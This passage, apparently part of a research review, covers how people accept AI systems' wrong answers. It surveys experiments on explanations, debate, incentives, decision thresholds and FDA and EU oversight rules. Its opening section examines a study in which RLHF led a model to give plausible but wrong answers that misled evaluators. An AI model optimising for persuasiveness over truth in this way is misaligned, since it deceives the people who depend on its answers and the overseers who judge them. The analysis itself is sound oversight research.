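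The time limit probably made the problem worse, because three minutes is not long enough to read 5,000 tokens closely. A more serious objection concerns the training itself. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the training code and found that it had cut the passages to about 480 tokens. They estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was never given the passage at all. Neither the language model nor the reward model could learn much about which answers were correct, so plausibility was the main thing left to reward.

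Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the training with full passages, a newer version of Llama that could handle them, and a prompt to reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though they did not see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell. They tested only the version with general preferences and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human raters often work with limited information too.

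The evaluators' false acceptance rates are still valid measurements of how people responded to that model. They are good evidence that people find wrong answers much harder to reject when the model that wrote them was rewarded for plausibility and had little chance to learn what is true, but weak evidence of how much ordinary training has this effect, since a competent developer would try to give both programs the information they need.

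### Arguments for both sides

Showing people the opposing argument as well can make an argument for a wrong answer less likely to mislead them, but it can also lower their overall accuracy. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT had judged wrongly, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the much larger number that ChatGPT had judged correctly. Overall accuracy works out at about 69%, compared with 74% for a single explanation.

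The 56% is also only six points above the 50% that guessing would have given. People who saw both arguments received no verdict from ChatGPT, so some of the improvement may come from not having a wrong recommendation to follow. Many compared the two arguments and chose the stronger, which works badly when the model can write a strong argument for a false claim. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for career wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim put Torre third, its argument against put him fifth, and both cited Wikipedia.

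In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested explanations as a remedy, using DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight of the model's answers, half of which were wrong.

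| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Full chain of reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The two-sided explanation had the lowest false acceptance rate, and the argument for the answer had the highest. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so the seven-point difference between the two-sided explanation and the bare answer could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues found that people who saw the full chain of reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. This result is more favorable to chains of reasoning than their conclusion, which is that the chains make people accept answers regardless of whether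 they are right.

The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, not the false acceptance rate. It was lower for the one-sided argument (43.9%) than for the bare answer (47.3%), but only because the argument raised acceptance of right answers more than it also raised acceptance of wrong ones. Participants liked the one-sided argument best and found it helpful in 83% of cases, against 72% for the two-sided version.

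Debate takes the same idea further by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers and respond to each other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debate statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate with three short turns for each side, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single copy of the model argued for one statement, which was false half the time, and answered questions. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

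The debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and afterwards the two groups were only nine points apart. More than 40% of the people who read a debate still chose the false statement. Carro and colleagues describe earlier results on debate as mixed. Debates have helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but without that advantage they have not consistently beaten asking the judge the question directly. So the evidence favours two-sided arguments as a way to make wrong answers less persuasive, but readers often still can't tell which side is right.

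### When a reader can check the explanation

A person who has only the explanation can do little more than look for contradictions in it, and gaps are harder to find. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) altered chains of reasoning to introduce errors and asked people to judge them. People seldom noticed missing steps, possibly because readers fill them in without thinking. Those who agreed more with the model's verdict and trusted it more also detected fewer errors.

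Readers who know the subject can check an explanation against their own knowledge, but they also need it less. In the experiment with exam problems, participants who said they knew the answer made correct judgments 77% of the time with a one-sided argument and 80% with no explanation. Participants who said they couldn't solve the problem were correct 51% of the time with the argument, about what guessing would give. The first group was small, so the difference between 77% and 80% means little, but the gap between 77% and 51% is large.

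Explanations worked much better in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam that Bansal's team had also used. According to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanation agreed with 89.2% of the system's right answers, compared with 62.5% for people who saw only the answer. When the system was wrong, people who saw the explanation reached the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who didn't. In most of the other experiments, explanations made people do worse when the system was wrong.

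One likely reason for the benefit is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of the explanation against the question. That can't be the whole reason, because the arguments Bansal's team wrote for the same exam made people worse at catching errors. A model's explanation of a wrong answer may also contain weak points that a careful human author would have removed. If so, the benefit could shrink as models produce more convincing explanations.

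Outside documents can also help people check an answer when the question doesn't contain it. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, everyone had the source documents. People used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts when they had no explanation and 39.5% when a language model had explained its verdict. A third group, whose explanations described what made the system more or less certain, used 32.1%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The task also made it easy to be cautious, because people who didn't want to use a verdict could choose to "do more research" and didn't have to declare it wrong. Even so, the experiment is reasonable evidence that an explanation does less harm when people have the sources in front of them.

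The explanations led people to read less of that evidence. Without them, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55 to 57% in the two groups that had them. But reading more doesn't guarantee a better judgment. The people who had both ten Wikipedia paragraphs and ChatGPT's explanation spent as long on each claim as those who had only the paragraphs, yet when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for the paragraphs-only group. With 16 people in each group, that difference is uncertain, but there is no sign that the explanation helped people use the paragraphs.

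These results broadly fit Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps when a person can use it to check the answer. A generated explanation helps most when it includes specific details that are easy to check, such as the two population figures for Brazil. A reader with only the two conflicting rankings for Joe Torre had to guess.

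## Reasoning puzzles with money at stake

A reasoning puzzle, like an LSAT question, contains everything needed to check an answer. Someone who accepts a wrong answer to an easy puzzle probably didn't check it, so puzzles are a good way to test whether people check more when a mistake costs them money. González and colleagues also paid people for good decisions, but paid everyone on the same terms, so their experiment can't show what difference the money made.

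In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs x, then x + (x + $1.00) = $1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents. Finding that answer takes a little algebra or trial and error, but a single addition is enough to reject "10 cents".

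### A chatbot with hidden instructions

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants, who each tried to solve seven puzzles. Most participants had a ChatGPT window, running GPT-4o, next to the puzzles and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. It responded normally to questions about anything else.

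In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. People without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. They consulted it only a little more than half the time, and both figures include the puzzles on which they didn't.

The chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Average self-rated confidence was 77% among people who had the chatbot and 65% among those who didn't. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

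### Two acceptance figures

Two false acceptance rates from this work are commonly cited. In the first experiment, people accepted the wrong answer on 79.8% of the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong and they had opened it. The other figure, 73.2%, covers the same kind of puzzle across all three experiments and a small extra online group, so it includes people who worked under a time limit and people who were paid for correct answers.

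| Experiment and condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Both figures count only the puzzles on which people opened the chatbot. In the first experiment, people opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, and accepted its answer on 79.8% of those. They therefore accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot on about 42% of all such puzzles.

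Many of these people would also have got the puzzle wrong on their own, since the chatbot gave the wrong answer that comes to mind first. Across all puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, having access to it lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. People opened it on 52.8% of these puzzles. If it had no effect when they left it closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they opened it. On this estimate, roughly a third of the wrong answers that people accepted replaced a right answer they would otherwise have given.

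Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their pooled analysis, however, they counted every accepted wrong answer as surrender, even if the participant had tried to check it and made a mistake. The results are therefore clear evidence of what people answered, but weaker evidence of how little they thought about it.

### Time pressure

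In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone had the chatbot for all but one randomly placed puzzle, which they solved alone. The time limit lowered accuracy on that puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it did not make people more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. They accepted 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without it.

The time limit did make it harder to replace a wrong answer with the right one. In the pooled analysis, people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and solved the puzzle themselves only 6% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than without time pressure. They more often rejected the wrong answer and then gave another wrong one. Shaw and Nave conclude that time pressure increased surrender, but they compared accepted errors with corrected ones, and most of the change came from the fall in corrections.

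When the chatbot was right, it was especially useful to people in a hurry. Those who used it at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles on which it was set to give the right answer, about twice the share solved by people working alone in the same time.

### Payment and feedback

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. Immediately after each puzzle, they also learned whether they had been right. The other 212 got neither. Payment and feedback together lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 80.0% to 57.7%, while acceptance of right answers rose slightly. People were therefore more selective, not just less trusting of the chatbot.

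The table shows how many puzzles each group solved.

| | Without chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback helped people solve puzzles, with or without the chatbot, but did not stop its errors from pulling their scores well below what they scored alone. People in this group solved 64% of puzzles alone but only 46% when the chatbot was set to be wrong, a gap of 19 points. The gap in the other group was 12 points.

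Because the same people received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't separate the two effects. Payment gives people a reason to make an effort. Feedback shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes, and probably also that the obvious answer to this kind of puzzle tends to be wrong. Outside an experiment, mistakes often have consequences, but people seldom find out about them within seconds. If feedback caused most of the drop to 57.7%, that figure overstates what having something at stake would achieve on its own.

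In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested the effect of payment, and they describe no feedback during the task. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the paid groups, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing.

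In the last of their five experiments, with 853 participants, the AI's suggestion appeared automatically next to each question. The paid groups also saw a reminder of the payment rule with each question. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| | Right answer | Declined to answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 39% | 34% |
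| AI, no payment | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| AI, payment | 14% | 7% | 79% |

Payment reduced wrong answers by about 13 points among people who saw the AI's suggestions. But even with payment, they gave more than twice as many wrong answers as people who saw no suggestions. Some of the wrong answers may not have been the ones the AI suggested, so these figures are not false acceptance rates.

When participants could choose whether to consult the AI, payment made them do so less often. The average fell from 5.44 to 4.93 questions out of six in the third experiment, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in the fourth. In the third experiment, participants also rated their confidence on a 100-point scale. Without payment, the average was 30 for people without AI and 76 for people with it, although those with AI were right far less often.

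So money alone makes people more careful, but these results don't show how much feedback adds. A film question is much harder to check than a puzzle, because a person who has forgotten the uniform can't work out its color. The payments also differed, since Shaw and Nave deducted nothing for wrong answers.

### Who accepted wrong answers

Shaw and Nave also asked participants how much they trusted AI and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking (*need for cognition*). A two-minute test measured their ability to solve unfamiliar problems (*fluid intelligence*). Across the three experiments, the more people trusted AI, the more likely they were to accept a wrong answer rather than correct it. The odds were about 4.4 times as high with each increase of one standard deviation in trust. They were roughly half as high with the same increase in need for cognition, and almost two-thirds lower with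 the same increase in fluid intelligence.

Trust was the most consistent predictor of whether people followed the chatbot. Need for cognition and fluid intelligence, for example, did not predict this in the second experiment. But participants rated their trust after finishing the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may partly explain their ratings. People who had relied on it without noticing a mistake had reason to rate it higher than people who had caught its errors.

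### When accepting an answer without checking makes sense

Shaw and Nave think surrender can be rational. If a system is usually more accurate than the person using it, deferring to it may be the best policy, even though it means accepting some errors. Their first experiment supports this. Averaged over the chatbot's right and wrong answers, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it. If people behaved the same way at other levels of accuracy, a chatbot would raise their scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

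The effort of solving a problem gives people another reason to defer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a person who can either accept a system's answer or work out their own. A correct answer earns a reward, a wrong one incurs a penalty, and working it out has a cost in effort. The expected payoff from accepting is:

P(system right) × reward − P(system wrong) × penalty

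The payoff from solving the problem has the same form, with the person's own chances in place of the system's and the cost of effort subtracted. Comparing the two shows that accepting pays at least as well when:

P(system right) ≥ P(person right) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose the reward and the penalty are 10 cents each, the effort is worth 2 cents, and the person would be right 60% of the time. The last term is 2 ÷ 20, or 10 percentage points, so it makes sense to accept answers from a system that is right only 50% of the time. If the reward and penalty rise to $1 each, the system has to be right at least 59% of the time. People should therefore become more selective as the stakes rise, and in the payment experiments they did. In experiments without payment, participants lose little by being wrong, so their high acceptance rates may partly reflect indifference.

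This calculation counts only what the person deciding stands to lose, not harm to someone else, such as a patient. It treats solving the problem as the only alternative to accepting the answer. With the bat and ball, checking an answer takes much less effort than finding one, so even a small reward should justify the addition that rules out 10 cents. The calculation also ignores that people don't know the true probabilities. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people delegate according to their beliefs and confidence, not objective accuracy alone.

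The effect of a payment depends on what it rewards as well as its size. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted images with help from an AI system, and paid some of them extra for correct answers they worked out themselves. When the bonus applied only to images where the system had low confidence, people relied less on its wrong answers and made better decisions overall. When the bonus applied to every image, some people pursued it at the expense of accuracy.

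### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

No popular chatbot gets half of such easy puzzles wrong, so Shaw and Nave had to instruct theirs to make mistakes. The film questions are also unrepresentative, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose them to make one model fail. When they tried three newer models in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

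This matters less for the false acceptance rate than for estimates of how many errors people accept in everyday life. Participants didn't know how often the chatbot would be wrong, and many had probably formed their habits with products that are usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants' deference can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But deferring may be reasonable for someone who expects an AI system to be reliable and sees no sign that it isn't.

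Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people would be as reluctant to say "I don't know" if the AI were usually right. Payment and feedback might also help less with a better system. In the puzzle experiment, about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so people who received feedback could learn within a few minutes that they needed to check. They would have far fewer chances to learn this from a system that errs once in 100 answers.

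## Why a wrongly accepted answer weighs more in medicine

People who accepted a wrong answer in the puzzle and film experiments lost very little, but a patient can lose far more. How sure a person should be before accepting an answer therefore depends on the stakes as well as the system's reliability.

### The acceptance threshold

Suppose that accepting a right answer gains B, accepting a wrong one costs C, and rejecting an answer is worth nothing. As in the calculation by Holstein and colleagues, accepting an answer that has a probability p of being right is worth p × B − (1 − p) × C on average. This is above zero when p × (B + C) is greater than C, so the rule is to accept only when:

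p > C ÷ (B + C)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. When the two are equal, as in the trivia experiment by González and colleagues, it is 50%. If the harm from a wrong answer is 20 times the benefit of a right one, the threshold is 20 ÷ 21, or 95.2%. The last column of the table gives the average value per question of accepting every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time.

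| Cost of accepting a wrong answer | Threshold | Value of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| C = B | 50% | +0.8B |
| C = 5B | 83.3% | +0.4B |
| C = 9B | 90% | 0 |
| C = 20B | 95.2% | −1.1B |

If people accept every answer, the same system is valuable at equal stakes and harmful at the higher ones. They can do better by accepting only the answers that are most likely to be right. Suppose that 800 of the system's 1,000 answers are each 98% likely to be right and the other 200 are 58% likely, which still averages 90%. With C = 20B, a user who accepts only the first 800 gains 784B from right answers and loses 320B from wrong ones, a net gain of about 0.46B per question over all 1,000. This requires calibrated confidence or some other way to tell the two groups apart.

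Medicine has had a rule of this kind for half a century. In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, when no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their formula:

Treatment threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + B ÷ H)

Here B is how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off a healthy patient is with it. B therefore includes what a sick patient loses by going without treatment. The formula equals H ÷ (B + H), which is the acceptance threshold with H in place of C.

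The threshold for treating can be very low. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider patients who have had a blood clot in a vein and could keep taking a drug that prevents another but can cause bleeding. These patients are already known to be at risk, so the doctor needs to know how high the risk of a second clot must be to justify the drug:

Risk threshold = weight given to the treatment's harm × risk of that harm ÷ share of clots prevented

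Suppose, using invented figures, that the drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of second clots. If a patient considers a bleed as bad as a clot, the drug is worthwhile when the risk of another clot without the drug exceeds 2.5%. If the patient considers a bleed twice as bad, the threshold is 5%. Two patients with the same risk can therefore reasonably make different choices.

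Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that doctors have not used the original model widely, because its thresholds often seemed implausibly far from those doctors use in practice. The model is more useful for showing which way a change in the stakes moves a decision than for calculating an exact threshold.

### When rejecting an answer has consequences

A person who rejects an answer still has to do something, so rejection is rarely worth exactly nothing. If it is worth R on average, the threshold becomes:

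p > (C + R) ÷ (B + C)

R is negative when rejection does harm, for example by delaying treatment. With C = 20B, a delay that does 2B of harm lowers the threshold from 95.2% to 85.7%. Accepting answers from the system that is right 90% of the time then makes sense, because accepting them loses 1.1B on average and rejecting them loses 2B. R is positive when there is a good alternative. If the doctor can ask a specialist, and doing so is worth 0.5B after allowing for the time it takes, the threshold rises from 95.2% to 97.6%.

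This version assumes that rejecting an answer has the same value whether the answer was right or wrong. A delay usually does the most harm when the answer was right, because the patient is waiting for a treatment that would have worked. B should include that extra loss.

A doctor can also order a further test before deciding whether to treat. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between.

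The same approach works for an AI system's answer. Suppose a person loses K by checking the answer, and the check always reveals whether it is right. Checking is worth p × B − K, because the person loses K on every check but accepts only right answers. Checking is better than rejecting the answer unchecked when p is above K ÷ B, and better than accepting it unchecked when p is below 1 − K ÷ C.

If checking an answer takes effort worth a tenth of B, and C = B, checking is worthwhile when the answer is between 10% and 90% likely to be right. If C = 20B, the upper limit rises to 99.5%, so a careful person would check almost everything. With the system that is right 90% of the time, checking every answer would then gain 0.8B per question, while accepting every answer unchecked would lose 1.1B.

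Real checks are less reliable than this, and some can't change the decision. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give the example of an exercise test where the probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal result and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat at 76% has no reason to order the test. Similarly, opening an AI system's sources is pointless for someone who would accept the answer regardless of what the sources contained.

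### What makes the cost high

Some medical harm cannot be undone. A person who accepts a wrong answer about baseball can correct the mistake later without harm, but a wrong dose can kill a patient before anyone corrects it. A wrong answer can also do harm by keeping the patient from the right treatment. If a doctor accepts an answer that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion and gives the patient an antacid, the drug may be harmless, but the patient loses hours in which treatment for the heart would have done the most good.

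When a doctor accepts a wrong answer, the patient bears most of the harm, while the doctor gets some of the benefit in saved time. Suppose the harm from a wrong answer (C) is 20 times the benefit of a right one (B), but the doctor gives the harm only a tenth of its true weight. The doctor would then accept any answer with at least a 66.7% chance of being right, when the threshold should be 95.2%. Accepting answers from the system that is right 90% of the time would lead to an average loss of 1.1B per answer. Professional duty and the risk of being sued narrow the gap between the two thresholds, but may not close it.

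Software also repeats its errors. A doctor who misremembers a dose endangers their own patients, but a popular system may give the same wrong dose to thousands of doctors. A repeated error can injure many people before anyone notices the pattern, and a second doctor who consults the same system does not provide an independent check. This repetition doesn't raise the threshold for any single answer, since the system repeats its right answers too.

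### US rules on advice that doctors can review

In the United States, software that helps doctors make decisions can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress took some of this software out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that change. The FDA revised this guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with a further version on January 29. The guidance is not legally binding, but the law it interprets is. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets four criteria:

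- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace the professional's judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

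The fourth criterion is the most relevant to false acceptance. The FDA notes that automation bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice (errors of commission) or to fail to act because the system did not prompt them (errors of omission). It also says this bias increases in urgent situations, because users lack time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion and still counts as a medical device.

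In one of its examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency would regulate the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The agency makes a similar distinction between advice on chronic low back pain and advice on acute back pain after an injury.

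The FDA cites a 2004 conference paper for the link between urgency and automation bias. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment supports the FDA's policy better than this explanation, because time pressure reduced corrections without increasing acceptance of wrong answers. A doctor in a hurry may likewise suspect an error but have no time to find the correct treatment.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software uses and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also point out anything unusual about the individual case, such as missing data. In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatment options for kidney failure, identifies the guidelines it follows, and describes how the patient's details match their criteria. This is close to the checkable explanations that Fok and Weld favor.

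However, the criterion concerns what a professional is able to review, and the professional may not actually review it. Most people in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues never opened a source. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether their design works for users, but it sets no maximum false acceptance rate.

In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, the FDA considered urgency and automation as part of the third criterion, when deciding whether software was directing a professional's judgment, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. The 2026 revision removed most of that language and added urgency and automation to the fourth criterion, according to the National Law Review.

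Under its current guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether there was only one appropriate option. This could matter for false acceptance, because a doctor who sees one recommendation has nothing to compare it with. Even so, the law firm Covington concluded in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision was not a fundamental move toward deregulation.

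Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers does not qualify for the exemption and counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its device requirements for some of this software. Treating it differently from software for doctors makes sense because patients are usually less able to judge the basis for medical advice, and so more likely to accept a wrong answer.

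### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, if device law requires an outside body to assess them. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

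- understand what the system can and cannot do
- monitor it and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output
- disregard or override its output
- interrupt the system where necessary

The article, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes automation bias as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. The online guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26 also requires organizations that use a high-risk system, such as hospitals, to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

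Awareness alone may not help much. Participants in the experiment by Lamm and colleagues knew how often the system erred, yet accepted more than half of its wrong answers. The power to override a system protects a patient only if the doctor notices the error. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance limits how many errors users may miss.

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The last of the Act's rules were due to take effect by August 2, 2027, but an amendment adopted in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, changed the timetable. High-risk requirements for medical devices now apply from August 2, 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

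Even then, Article 14 may apply only in part. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the European Commission limit several requirements, including Article 14's, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify these limits, which must not lower the overall level of protection.

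The Commission had proposed a bigger change in December 2025. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, it would have kept AI medical devices within the scope of the Act but exempted them from its high-risk requirements. When European Parliament committees considered a similar change in 2026, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without any meaningful high-risk obligations. The industry body MedTech Europe reports that the member states' position prevailed, so devices must comply with both the AI Act and device law.

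The debate has since moved to a separate reform of device law. On December 3, 2026, the Parliament's health committee supported removing requirements that appear in both laws, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. So it is still uncertain which oversight rules will apply to AI devices in 2028.

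### Harm from rejecting right answers

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which correspond to 1 − p and C in the acceptance rule. The definition has no counterpart to B, the benefit that a patient loses when a doctor rejects a right answer. Rejecting a right answer can also injure a patient, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning about a drug interaction.

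Wrongly rejecting some medical answers is more dangerous than wrongly accepting them. Suppose a system advises someone with chest pain to go to a hospital. Accepting the advice may save the person's life if it is right, and would waste an afternoon and perhaps lead to some unnecessary tests if it is wrong. If that loss (C) is a twentieth of the benefit (B), the threshold for accepting the advice is only a 4.8% chance that it is right. The threshold is far higher for advice to stay at home with the same pain, because wrongly accepting it could be fatal.

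A rule that counts only how often doctors accept wrong answers can therefore make care worse. For example, a developer might add a warning that makes doctors more cautious about every answer, right or wrong. The table uses invented acceptance rates for 1,000 answers, 900 of them right.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 30% |
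| Number of right answers rejected | 45 | 270 |
| Number of wrong answers accepted | 60 | 30 |
| Total loss if C = B | 105B | 300B |
| Total loss if C = 20B | 1,245B | 870B |

The warning halves the false acceptance rate, preventing 30 false acceptances, but it also causes doctors to reject another 225 right answers. It is therefore worthwhile only if C is more than 7.5 times B. If the system were right 99% of the time and doctors accepted answers at the same rates, C would have to be more than 82.5 times B. So general warnings become harder to justify as systems improve, unless they help doctors tell right answers from wrong ones.

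This is a good argument against judging a system by false acceptance alone, but it doesn't show that the two errors are equally serious. With C = 20B, the warning in the table is still worth having. Researchers can report the two errors separately, either as acceptance rates for right and wrong answers or, when doctors answer twice, as errors corrected and errors introduced. A single accuracy score gives both errors the same weight, which is rarely appropriate in medicine.

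Separate figures also let people apply their own weights, as the two patients with different views of bleeding would need to. They don't have to agree on an exact value for C, the harm of a false acceptance. Someone who sets it at 10 times B and someone who sets it at 50 times B would both keep the warning for the system that is right 90% of the time and remove it for the one that is right 99% of the time.

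## Medical questions answered by a search engine that expresses doubt

A general warning makes people reject right answers as well as wrong ones. A system could instead express doubt about particular answers, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Kim and colleagues (2024) tested such phrases in a fictional search engine, using answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had written in July 2023. Search assistants have changed a great deal since then, so the experiment is out of date as a test of the technology, but it is still one of the better tests of how people react to doubt, partly because it included a group that never saw the AI.

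### Eight questions and four groups

The results cover 404 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk in September 2023. The researchers discarded another 252 responses that failed quality checks, and some of these responses seemed to come from bots. Participants received a flat $5 and could use any source they liked.

Everyone answered the same eight yes-or-no medical questions. The researchers chose questions that most people couldn't answer from memory and that a web search wouldn't settle immediately. The search engine, "AI system A", was right on four and wrong on four. There were four groups:

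- 114 people saw no AI answers and did not know about the system.
- 104 people saw plain AI answers.
- 92 people saw AI answers, half of which opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like".
- 94 people saw AI answers, half of which opened with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

The wrong answers were real Copilot mistakes, and a careful reader could have caught some of them. When asked whether the allergy drug Benadryl contains more antihistamine than Rhinocort, Copilot answered no, but explained that Benadryl contains an antihistamine and Rhinocort contains a steroid. When asked whether deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of the contraceptive pill Ocella, it answered yes, but described the condition only as a serious side effect. One of the two sources for that answer was a law firm's page about Ocella lawsuits.

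The expression of doubt replaced the "Yes" or "No" that opened each plain answer. People who saw the doubt therefore also had to work out the system's answer from the rest of the text, which may explain some of the effect.

### Agreement and accuracy

| Group | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
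| Impersonal doubt on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |

People who never saw the system's answers matched them 58.4% of the time, so only about 22 percentage points of the 80.9% agreement rate can be attributed to the system. The 58.4% is above the 50% expected from guessing because people without the AI also did better on the questions that the system got right.

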